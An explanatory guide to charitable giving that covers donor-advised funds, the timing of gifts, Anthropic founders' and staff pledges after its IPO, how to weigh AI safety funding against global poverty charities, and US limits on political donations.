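Defenders of donor-advised funds cite their speed, ease of use and payout rate of 25.3%, about five times what a foundation must distribute. Donors at DAFgiving360 (formerly Schwab Charitable) made more than 1.5 million grants in 2025, worth $9.9 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Dafgiving360 donors boost 2025 grants to nearly $10B* (2026). That was 28% more than the year before. A foundation could hardly handle grants averaging $6,600 as cheaply.

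The payout rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *DAF assets 250 billion and counting* defines it as one year's grants divided by the previous year's total assets, which makes the rate look higher when assets are growing fast. The same grants come to just under 20% of assets at the end of 2024. More importantly, the 25% is an average across millions of accounts, whereas the 5% rule binds every foundation. With accounts of equal size, the payout rate would also be 25% if one donor in four emptied an account each year and the other three gave nothing.

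Critics are right that nothing forces an individual donor-advised fund (DAF) account to pay out, though DAFs as a whole pay out much faster than the minimum required of foundations, as their defenders say. A couple can address this weakness by writing down a rule when they open the account, such as granting at least a third of the balance every year.

### The Peterson family and WaterStone

A couple's own rule helps only if the sponsor cooperates. Gordon Peterson, a property investor, opened the Peterson Family Stewardship Fund in 2005 to support Christian ministries. He chose as its sponsor WaterStone, the trading name of the Christian Community Foundation in Colorado Springs. His son Philip says he became the fund's sole adviser after Ruth Peterson, the family's matriarch, died in 2021.

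Philip Peterson sued WaterStone in federal court in Denver on 15 January 2026 over a donor-advised fund that holds about $21 million. He alleges that WaterStone has cut off all communication with him since early 2024 and revoked his access to information about the account, according to Colorado Politics' *Lawsuit filed against Christian-focused charitable fund in Colorado Springs with Tebow connection* (2026). He also alleges that WaterStone has declined to carry out his grant recommendations, according to a CNBC report cited in InvestmentNews' *Multimillion-dollar donor-advised fund lawsuit puts spotlight on control risks* (2026).

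Whoever is right about the facts, the law gives the sponsor a strong position. The tax deduction depends on the sponsor having exclusive legal control of the money, so the family keeps only the privilege of giving advice. Kohout, in *New lawsuit tests the limits of donor advised fund advisory privileges*, observes that donors and their successors often take this privilege for granted. In the National Association of Estate Planners and Councils' *February, 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the lawyer Richard Fox raises the unresolved question of whether advice that doesn't bind the sponsor can still be a legal interest that the sponsor must honour in good faith.

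Earlier cases are mostly discouraging for donors. In 2021 a federal court in California dismissed a donor's suit against Schwab Charitable for lack of standing, without considering its merits (Fox, *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*). Greenleaf Trust (2026) sees a little hope for donors in an appeal ruling, although the court rejected that DAF adviser's claim. The court distinguished between complaints about how a sponsor manages the money and complaints that it has ignored the donor's advice. It seemed to accept that the right to advise might be enforceable, but the donor had not argued, as Peterson does, that this right had been infringed.

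The sponsor's own purposes matter too. WaterStone makes grants only to organisations whose mission doesn't conflict with its statement of faith, according to MinistryWatch. Gordon Peterson presumably wanted that, but his heirs and their heirs might not. A family interested in AI risk should ask a sponsor in advance whether it approves grants to small new organisations, who takes over when an adviser dies, and whether the family can move the balance to another sponsor. Critics count such transfers as recycling, but they may be the only option for an adviser who has fallen out with a sponsor, and the sponsor still has to agree.

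With $21 million, the Petersons could have afforded a foundation and kept control within the family, but they would have faced lower deduction limits, a compulsory payout and a public tax return. A foundation makes little sense for a $50,000 account, and a donor who worries about control can give the money away sooner.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose invested money earns a return of r a year after inflation, and the good that a dollar can do falls by d a year, because other donors take the best opportunities or because time runs out. A gift that waits n years then does this many times as much good as the same gift today:

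[(1 + r) × (1 − d)]ⁿ

Waiting does more good than giving now when the number in the square brackets is greater than 1, which happens when d is smaller than r ÷ (1 + r). With a 7% return, the two options do equal good if opportunities get worse by about 6.5% a year. At that return, $100,000 held for ten years does as much good as $145,000 given now if opportunities get worse by 3% a year, but only as much as $39,000 if they get worse by 15% a year.

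The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for giving later. Most people prefer to have money sooner, and markets pay a return to those willing to wait. A donor who cares as much about people in the next century as about people today can collect this return without minding the delay. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that it would be a striking coincidence if, of all the times in history, the present were the one when money could do the most for humanity's long-term future. Later donors will also know more, so those who doubt that this is the crucial moment have reason to save.

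The formula can include learning as a one-off gain. Suppose that three years of study lets a couple choose grants that do 20% more good per dollar. With r at 7% and d at 8%, waiting multiplies the value of their gift by 1.14, so it is worthwhile. With d at 15%, waiting multiplies the value by 0.90, so giving at the start would be better. They could also spend a tenth of the money now and learn from the results.

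For AI risk, much of d depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Money for preventing a catastrophe is worthless after the catastrophe, and probably worth much less once the dangerous period has passed safely. A donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that this window closes within five years is in effect assuming a 13% chance that it closes each year. Investments would have to earn almost 15% a year to make up for that. If the donor's 50% point is 20 years away, a return of 3.5% is enough. A return of 7% breaks even if that point is about ten years away. MacAskill's argument from coincidence is about the whole of history, and evidence that AI is moving fast can outweigh it. Much of the dispute between patient and impatient donors to AI safety is therefore about forecasts, and the two sides may share the same ethics.

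Giving early can also earn a return, because a grant that pays a new group's first salaries lets it build a record, hire managers and use a much larger grant two years later. This matters especially now, when funders say they are short of people to investigate grants. For example, the charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, expects far more donations and has raised investment this year for a supply chain of $15 phones, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. Without the phones, it would struggle to deliver a sudden increase in cash.

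Donors also have to guess what other donors will do. If much more money is coming, others will soon fund today's best opportunities, which raises d for anyone who waits. Coefficient Giving reasoned this way when it increased its GiveWell allocation in July, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger, its chief executive, said that month that Coefficient wanted to spend faster partly because he expected more money from other donors, largely people who had grown rich in AI.

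### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has tied an unusually large share of its stock to charity. In June, it announced a confidential draft filing for a public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offer price of $83 had valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They rose at first, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported five days later that they had fallen below the offer price.

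All seven Anthropic founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Staff can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and about half take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. It has also put 5% of its stock into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

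The table values each promise at the offer price. The founders' holding of 1.69 billion shares comes from 世界新聞網's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The share count for staff pledges is TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion divided by about $95 a share. The other share counts come from UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Status |
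|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 million | $112 billion | Revocable |
| Public Benefit Fund | Nearly 850 million | $71 billion | Held by a company that Anthropic owns |
| Company match | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Reserved; depends on staff keeping their pledges |
| Staff pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | An outside estimate |

The promises total about $249 billion, or somewhat less if any founders' shares are also in the staff scheme. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of this giving depends on the share price. The promises cover about 3 billion shares, so every $10 fall in the price reduces their value by about $30 billion. That is sixteen times what the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to grant for AI safety in 2026.

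Almost all of this money is pledged, which is the weakest of three stages. In the second stage, the donor has irrevocably given away shares, perhaps to a donor-advised fund (DAF). In the third, the money has been granted, meaning it has reached a charity that will spend it.

The founders are still at the first stage. In the offering documents, Anthropic calls their pledges "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent", according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. Legally, they are like a couple with an LLC who still own everything and have not chosen recipients or dates. UNN also reports that each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. If those shares had cost them almost nothing, each would keep about $213 million after federal tax, which they could spend on lobbying groups, campaigns or anything else.

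Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna moved their stake in the company into an undisclosed non-profit last year so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL. Some Anthropic staff pledges will also go through donor-advised funds (DAFs), though it is unclear how many shares the funds already hold. TechCrunch expects the use of DAFs to limit the pledges' early effect, since a DAF can hold shares for as long as its adviser likes.

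Completed gifts are far smaller by comparison. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, but that money didn't come from the Public Benefit Fund. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers, a topic that has little to do with extinction. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, the fund is a separate limited liability company (LLC) and will not pay for political donations or lobbying. As an LLC, it doesn't have to pay out 5% a year.

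The most widely quoted forecast covers the whole industry. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, equal to about 6% of all American giving in 2024. Donors may not follow through on those intentions. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of peril around AI may make these donors quicker.

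### When should they give?

Many employees have no choice for now, because they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. When they can, the company match will matter more than any investment return. An employee with a three-to-one match who donates $100,000 of shares brings $400,000 to charity, and breaking a pledge to donate those shares would cost charity the same amount. If the company owes the match once the employee transfers the shares, it makes sense to donate early to a DAF and take time choosing grants. A DAF also gives privacy to donors whom many charities may soon ask for money.

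A DAF can sell Anthropic shares without paying tax on the gain, so the money doesn't have to stay in them. Keeping the shares could make sense because they might rise sharply if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work may be most urgent. But a crash could wipe out much of the budget just as charities were hiring in expectation of the money, as happened when Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune collapsed. Holding the shares also gives the account's adviser a reason to want Anthropic to do well, which is a conflict of interest if the adviser is funding research or advocacy that might slow the company down. Selling at least some of the shares as soon as the DAF receives them reduces both problems.

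Anthropic's founders have less reason to delay giving than most owners. Wealthy founders often keep their shares because giving them away would mean losing control of the company. Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of share, and each can give away 98% of the ordinary shares he or she had when the company listed and still have a say in how those votes are used. The better argument for delay is that nobody can yet spend $112 billion well. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". This is a reason to spread out the grants, but it doesn't justify keeping the pledges revocable.

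It is uncertain how much of the money will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will do well. Global health and animal charities are also preparing for the money, and at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. Adam Nash says that people working in AI "are giving now", but he runs Daffy, a DAF provider that works with Anthropic, and money arriving in Daffy accounts has only reached the second stage.

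A household with $10,000 can help by giving before wealthier donors are ready. A small AI safety group might have to decide in January whether to keep a researcher, while its likely donors may not give their shares until spring. A gift that covers the researcher's salary for those few months may be worth more than the same amount a year later, when the group may have several rich supporters.

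## Comparing AI risk with global poverty

A donor who has decided where to hold the money and when to give it still has to choose what to fund. A malaria net and a researcher's salary have no common unit of output, so people who compare them usually break the question into parts and estimate each one separately.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors in effective altruism ask how large a problem is (importance), how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability), and how little money already goes to it (neglectedness). According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed these questions around 2013, while he was at GiveWell. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned them into quantities that a donor can multiply. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses his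 definitions:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The donor multiplies them. The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a disease that kills 50,000 people a year. An extra $100,000 raises spending by 1%. If 1% more spending solves 0.1% of the problem, the gift saves 50 lives at $2,000 each.

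The result depends heavily on how broadly the donor defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, so malaria will beat "global health", the category it belongs to. Its figure for annual spending on global health is about $300 billion, which would make AI safety, at $1.85 billion, about 160 times more neglected. Compared with the $39 billion that donors give in health aid to poorer countries, AI safety would be about 21 times more neglected. A couple choosing between malaria nets and a research group would do better to compare those two programmes directly.

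### Why the next dollar buys less

Suppose each doubling of annual spending buys the same amount of progress. Going from $10 million to $20 million then costs $10 million, while going from $1 billion to $2 billion costs $1 billion and achieves no more. Each dollar added at the higher level does a hundredth as much good. With S for annual spending and k for the progress from one doubling:

progress = k × log₂ S

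progress per extra dollar = k ÷ (S × ln 2)

The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to current spending, so if spending were ten times higher, the next dollar would be worth a tenth as much.

Cotton-Barratt defends this as a rough law for fields that contain many different problems, because people tend to take the cheapest opportunities first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the US each year has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed a similar pattern in science, where the number of first-rate discoveries rose at a steady rate while resources multiplied.

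AI safety funding grew from about $9 million in 2017 to at least $1 billion in 2026. If the rule holds, a dollar now does 0.9% as much good as it did then, unless importance or tractability has risen. Their product would have to be 111 times higher to offset the fall completely. If a donor thought in 2017 that AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and now thinks the chance is 10%, their estimate of importance has risen tenfold, and tractability would still have to rise elevenfold. A large rise in tractability is plausible because researchers can now test their methods on powerful AI systems that did not exist in 2017, but nobody has measured it.

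The rule is also least reliable for young fields. Cotton-Barratt expects early returns to be better than logarithmic, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors to a new field grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If returns followed a square-root curve, the growth since 2017 would have cut the value of the next dollar to 9.5% of what it was. Open Philanthropy used a curve on which returns diminish even more slowly for GiveWell's grants, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum. On that curve, the next dollar would still have 17% of its 2017 value.

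Global health programmes can absorb money more easily. A charity that delivers vitamin A can often repeat its work in the next district, whereas a research group has to find another good idea and someone able to pursue it. Coefficient Giving says that, as it gives more, its returns from GiveWell's recommendations fall more slowly than those from its other health grants, partly because GiveWell supports so much direct delivery.

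### Is AI risk still neglected?

People who say AI safety is neglected often compare its funding with the money in the AI industry. Anthropic's seven founders sold almost $2 billion of shares in the November offering, slightly more than the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to grant to AI safety in the whole year. In the formula, however, neglectedness depends only on the money going towards solving the problem, so this comparison doesn't measure it. A rich industry may make the problem more important by bringing dangerous systems closer, and less tractable if companies can outspend anyone who wants to restrain them.

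*Safeguarding the Future*, an earlier report on existential risks by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, offered a more general reason to expect these risks to be neglected. Everyone benefits when one country or donor reduces such a risk, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Future generations would benefit most, but they can neither vote nor pay. The report recommended donating to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

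80,000 Hours points out that a lack of money is a good sign only if other people have ignored the problem for bad reasons. They might have good ones, such as knowing that nothing works. Donors who care about future generations much more than most people do should expect to find good opportunities that others have passed over.

Some parts of the field also get much less money than others. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor argues that policy work and advocacy get far less than technical research, and chooses where to give mainly on that basis. The post applies the same reasoning to animals. If there is a 20% chance that an AI that serves humans well will be bad for animals, and work on that danger gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, an extra dollar might do more good there. The donor still chose advocacy on existential risk, because the projects that looked best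 were at least as short of money.

One argument that AI risk is no longer neglected is that spending on it has grown. In 2017 a gift of $10 million would have doubled spending in the field, and now it would add about half a percent. Even well-known opportunities can wait for funding because Coefficient is short of staff to investigate them, rather than short of money. AI companies also employ safety researchers for their own commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, because the companies will already have tried many of the promising approaches. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness more weight than it can justify.

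AI risk is less neglected than it was, but so is global poverty. AI safety grants are on course to more than triple in 2026, which under the doubling rule would make the next dollar worth 31% of what it was worth a year earlier. In July, Coefficient halved the standard that its health grants have to meet. It will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, up from an implied limit of $50. By these figures, the value of an extra dollar has fallen further for AI risk than for poverty, although the AI figure comes from a theoretical curve and the poverty figure from a funder's judgement about real grants.

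### How much must $1 billion reduce the risk?

A donor can ask, without using the scores, what an AI grant would have to achieve to match the best poverty charities. To leave future generations aside for now, suppose a couple cares only about people alive today.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. These are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024. At $4,500 each, $1 billion would save about 222,000 lives. There are about 8.3 billion people in the world, so $1 billion spent on AI safety would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by

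222,000 ÷ 8,300,000,000 = 0.0027 percentage points,

or about one chance in 37,000. The answer changes directly with the assumed reduction:

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Compared with $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | $120 | 37 times better |
| 0.01 | 830,000 | $1,200 | 3.7 times better |
| 0.0027 | 222,000 | $4,500 | Equal |
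| 0.001 | 83,000 | $12,000 | 2.7 times worse |
| 0.0001 | 8,300 | $120,000 | 27 times worse |

The $4,500 figure slightly understates what the next poverty grant would spend to save a life. GiveWell (2021), in a guide it has since updated, compares two grants made in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine. One cost about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and the other $6,500 in Togo. Additional money has to go to places more like Togo. GiveWell measures grants against a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people, and it has lowered its minimum standard from eight times that benchmark to six. If the cost per life rises correspondingly, to $6,000, the AI grant has to cut extinction risk by only 0.002 percentage points to match it.

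Counting lives also leaves out how long people have left to live. The children these programmes save have most of their lives ahead of them, whereas an average person today might have 40 healthy years left. At Coefficient's limit of $100 per healthy year, $1 billion buys 10 million healthy years. Extinction would destroy about 332 billion, so spending $1 billion on AI risk would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points to break even, almost the same as before.

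The couple can use the formula to judge whether a grant could reach that figure. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 1%. On the logarithmic curve, adding $1 billion to $1.85 billion has 62% of the effect of a doubling. If a doubling would remove 1% of the risk, the extra money would cut the risk by 0.0062 percentage points, more than twice the reduction needed. If a doubling would remove only 0.1% of the risk, the extra money would achieve less than a quarter of the reduction needed. To break even, a doubling would have to remove 0.43% of the risk, or 0.043% if the chance of extinction is 10%.

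The break-even reduction is even smaller if the couple counts future generations. At roughly 130 million births a year, the next century would add 13 billion people to those who could die or never be born, which lowers the break-even reduction to about 0.001 percentage points. If the couple counts a trillion future lives, it falls to about 0.00002 percentage points, or one chance in 4.5 million. The children saved by malaria nets may have descendants too, but parents often have fewer children when they expect them to survive, so it is hard to know how much saving lives today adds to the population later.

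Different views on tractability explain many disagreements that seem to be about the moral status of people not yet born. A couple who give no weight to future people can still favour AI safety work if they think the money is effective enough, while a couple who care a great deal about the future can prefer malaria nets because they think AI safety work achieves almost nothing.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn on what research could achieve

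Two people who went on to direct a large share of the field's money argued early on, mainly about tractability. In a call recorded by GiveWell (2011), staff of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, named Jaan Tallinn among their most impressive supporters. They said he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could rebut the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. GiveWell's interviewer hadn't heard of Tallinn's support and said that a conversation with him might be persuasive.

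*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* is an edited transcript of a call between Karnofsky and Tallinn on 10 May 2011. Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI safe. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was to point out the problem, since many people building AI were not aware of it.

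Karnofsky was looking for something a grant could buy. He couldn't find a good way to assess the institute's team, and he saw few of the technical achievements he would expect from people hoping to make breakthroughs in AI. He also doubted the value of working so early, arguing that by the time anyone needed the research, people would probably have software that could do it far more efficiently. The idea of a safer "tool" AI, which he later developed in his 2012 critique, also came up in their exchange.

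Neither man persuaded the other. In the takeaways quoted by *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky said that they disagreed about philosophical matters, such as how to act on low probabilities, and about how people would probably use AI. Their differences had little to do with computer science. There was very little technical evidence, and better evidence would not have settled much of the disagreement.

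By January 2014 Karnofsky had moved partway toward Tallinn's concerns. In *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, and he resisted drawing a sharp line between these and existential risks. When he made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016, he explained that he had once assumed AI researchers had good reasons for not worrying but hadn't bothered to explain them, and had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one such reason. He dropped this assumption as he got to know the researchers and heard how they had responded at the Puerto Rico conference in 2015.

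Karnofsky's change of mind supports Tallinn's view that drawing attention to the problem was useful even when the institute had few research results to show. It is weaker evidence that the institute's research was good, because Karnofsky had changed his mind about the experts and didn't need to take back his complaint that the institute was hard to evaluate. A donor today can ask for much more evidence than he could in 2011, but the question he put to Tallinn is still worth asking any applicant.

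### Can anyone estimate such a small chance?

Estimates for AI are much weaker than GiveWell's estimates for bed nets, because nobody can observe a fall of 0.0027 percentage points in the risk of extinction. GiveWell can use trials that compared villages with and without nets, but it still calls its figures "extremely rough" and tells readers not to take them literally.

Donors usually build estimates of how much a grant reduces extinction risk from several guesses. A donor might guess that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, that a $1 billion programme has a 10% chance of changing what developers do, and that this change would remove 3% of the risk. Multiplied together, these guesses give a reduction of 0.003 percentage points, just enough to match the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's charities. The true figure would be about 0.0001 if each guess were three times too high and about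 0.08 if each were three times too low, so the grant could be 27 times worse or better than estimated. Errors of a factor of three in all three guesses would not be unusual.

The critics' more serious complaint is that large stakes can make any guess seem worth acting on. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an absurdly large reward. However little you trust the stranger, they can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. For years Karnofsky thought that he and MIRI's supporters disagreed mainly about this kind of argument. He later recognised that MIRI had coined the term and had always opposed such arguments.

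When the calculation counts only living people, however, the comparison is far from a Pascal's mugging. One chance in 37,000 is small, but people take precautions against everyday risks of that size, and the $1 billion is a large amount spread over many grants. As 80,000 Hours recommends, a donor can also assume that a programme does little good until evidence suggests otherwise. This won't produce a reliable number, but it prevents the size of the stakes from determining the result on its own. It also gives an advantage to poverty charities, whose evidence can overcome the initial scepticism more easily.

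The objection is much stronger when the calculation includes a trillion future lives. The required reduction in risk is then so small that almost no amount of doubt about the programme would rule out that reduction, which is a reason to distrust the calculation.

### Could the grants make things worse?

AI safety grants could worsen the problem they are meant to reduce, whereas malaria nets are unlikely to increase malaria deaths, even if some go unused. Research intended to make AI systems safer can also make them more useful and profitable, and warnings about powerful AI can attract people who want to build it. Yudkowsky himself helped DeepMind find its first investor.

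Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the most debated example. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* includes a question about whether Karnofsky regrets it. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and the grant gave Karnofsky a board seat, which Open Philanthropy hoped to use to encourage safety. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off a race among its competitors. Defenders can reply that OpenAI had far richer backers and would have gone ahead without the grant, so Open Philanthropy really bought influence. Outsiders can't measure how much safer that influence made the company.

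The donor in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* thinks that "a large minority" of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse, so the donor investigates organisations personally instead of relying on most grantmakers, and favours those that openly put the danger of extinction first. The donor considers advocacy for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI the least bad of several unpromising plans, but doesn't claim that it will probably succeed.

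The break-even calculation can include the chance of doing harm. If a programme has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected reduction is a fifth of what success would bring. A success would then have to cut the risk by about 0.013 percentage points to match GiveWell's charities. At even odds, the expected reduction is zero, however large a success would be. Donors can improve the odds by choosing work that is hard to turn into a more powerful product, such as studying how governments could enforce limits on AI. The possibility of harm is a good reason to reject particular grants, but to reject the whole cause on these grounds, a donor would have to believe that even carefully chosen grants are about as likely to do harm as good.

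### Thorstad's challenge to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned a different step, the inference that preventing extinction would save an enormous future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* he considers a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it will last an average of 1 ÷ r centuries, counting this one. That is 100 centuries at a risk of 1%, but only five at 20%.

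Now suppose a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of extinction falls by f × r, and each survival is worth v ÷ r, so the gain is

f × r × v ÷ r = f × v.

In this model, the value of removing this century's extinction risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but it also means a shorter future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Even a donor who removed all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one century, because humanity would face the same danger in every later century. So the model doesn't support the argument, often made by pessimists, that a high risk of extinction makes it more important to prevent.

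In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that many estimates of the value of the future take little account of how population size will change. For the future population to be very large, people must keep having enough children as well as avoid extinction.

The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century and the risk then drops to one in 10,000 per century, it can expect to survive for about 10,000 more centuries, which again makes reducing the present risk very valuable. Toby Ord, among others, has argued that humanity is in such a period. A safe and very capable AI might bring about the drop by helping people prevent wars and pandemics too. Thorstad answers that the risk must fall both steeply and fairly soon, and that supporters of this view need much better evidence than a plausible story. Someone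 who expects new technologies to keep creating dangers has little reason to believe that the present danger is temporary.

His criticism therefore weakens the claim that existential risk automatically outweighs everything else. It doesn't affect the break-even figure of 0.0027 percentage points, which leaves out future generations. Donors who accept his model can still support AI safety, but they need to believe that their money noticeably reduces the risk.

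### The claim of people who are poor now

Some donors would give to the global poor even if work on AI risk saved the same number of lives on average. In 2024 about 4.3 million children under five died in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and GiveWell calculates that 87.5% of child deaths in poorer countries would not happen if those countries had the death rates of rich ones. Families there need help today, and cheap medicine exists. These donors think a person who can prevent such a death has a duty to do so before paying for protection against a disaster that may never come. Others base the duty on justice, arguing that rich countries have helped keep poor ones poor.

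Many people also care how much each person benefits. A malaria net costs about $6 and saving a life with nets costs $5,500, so roughly one net in 900 prevents a death. At the break-even point, $1 billion for AI safety reduces each living person's chance of dying by one in 37,000. The benefit from one net is about 40 times as large. Both programmes save the same expected number of lives, but someone who thinks the strongest individual claim should come first will choose the nets.

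In reply, supporters of AI safety point out that the poor would also die in an extinction, and would have had the least say over the technology that caused it. They also question ranking claims one at a time. Governments add up small benefits to many people when they fund road safety or vaccines, and few people think this is wrong. But this answer works only for people willing to add up benefits. Someone who believes in a particular duty to the poor doesn't have to accept it, and better forecasts about AI won't change that.

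The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that studies how rich countries can help poorer ones, makes a more practical case to people with new AI wealth. Many of them worry that poverty charities couldn't use the money. CGD's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* points out that the US government gave out about that much in foreign aid in 2025, after an average of $75 billion in the previous three years. The post gives estimates for several programmes:

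- Vaccinating 500 million children over four years could save eight to nine million lives. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, could use $4 billion to $5 billion to expand malaria vaccination by 2030.
- The International Rescue Committee treats 600,000 children a year for severe wasting, the deadliest form of malnutrition. It could treat 10 million a year within five years for $450 million annually, and the cost per child would fall from $67 to $44.
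- A programme that gives very poor families livestock, coaching and other support costs about $250 per person. Reaching the 52 million people whom existing organisations could serve in the countries where they already work would cost $13 billion.
- Catch-up teaching for every child who is in school but can't read would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, then about $600 million a year.

If CGD is right, the returns from poverty giving will fall slowly as donations grow, and treating wasting will get cheaper with scale. This is an advantage over AI safety for a donor with a billion dollars, but it matters less to a household with $10,000, whose gift is too small to change the returns in either field. CGD's writers admit that they have worked closely with some of the organisations they recommend. Several of their figures are one-off costs or cover more than one year, so together they aren't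 a plan for spending $50 billion every year.

Other people who want more money for poverty are less confident that it could be spent quickly. CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* warns that charities delivering services in person grow slowly because organisations are hard to expand. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, reports that GiveDirectly's chief executive also has doubts about a large influx of new money. However, CGD cites GiveDirectly's estimate that it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years, compared with the roughly $100 million it spent on its international programmes in 2024. CGD mainly recommends using large existing organisations, such as Gavi and the World Bank, and earmarking donations for their most effective programmes.

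Expecting rapid progress in AI can also strengthen the case for giving to the poor now. Coefficient and Good Ventures think that advanced AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that less aid is needed later. But a child who dies of malaria next year won't benefit from that wealth. They treat shorter AI timelines as a reason to speed up spending of money already set aside for global health.

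## Deciding whether to give to political causes

Governments can do more about AI risk or poverty than any private donor, so some donors try to influence governments instead of funding research or malaria nets. They can have quite different aims:

- Some want a particular AI law or rule, whoever is in office, and fund advocacy for it.
- Some support candidates because of the candidates' positions on AI.
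- Others have a broader goal, such as defending democracy or helping one party win. AI may be one of their reasons or have nothing to do with it.

One gift can't always serve all of a donor's aims. Scott Wiener, whose campaigning led to a California law that makes AI companies plan for catastrophes, ran for Congress in 2026 against another Democrat. Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things, concluded in *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* that Wiener was an especially good choice for donors who cared most about AI safety, but that donors who simply wanted Democrats to win had no reason to support him.

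### Who may fund what

| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy advocacy | Research, education and general support for charities, but no grants earmarked for lobbying | In practice, 501(c)(3) charities, including those that lobby a little | Any charity or 501(c)(4), without limit |
| Candidates chosen for their AI positions | Nothing | Nothing | Up to $3,500 per candidate per election; unlimited gifts to super PACs |
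| Democracy or a party | Nonpartisan charities only | Nonpartisan charities only | Also parties, within limits, and super PACs |

A foundation can fund a 501(c)(4) if it supervises the grant and the money goes only to non-political work, but most foundations avoid the extra paperwork.

Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), one person could give a candidate $7,000 across the primary and general elections, which have separate limits. A couple who support candidates as well as charities, as Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise do, could give $14,000. Each person could also give $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which passes money on to candidates, and $44,300 a year to each of a party's national committees. Those committees have further accounts for buildings, legal costs and conventions, so one person using every account could give a single party about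 $1.06 million a year.

A super PAC can accept gifts of any size, including from companies, and spend the money supporting or attacking candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Only American citizens and permanent residents may make these political contributions.

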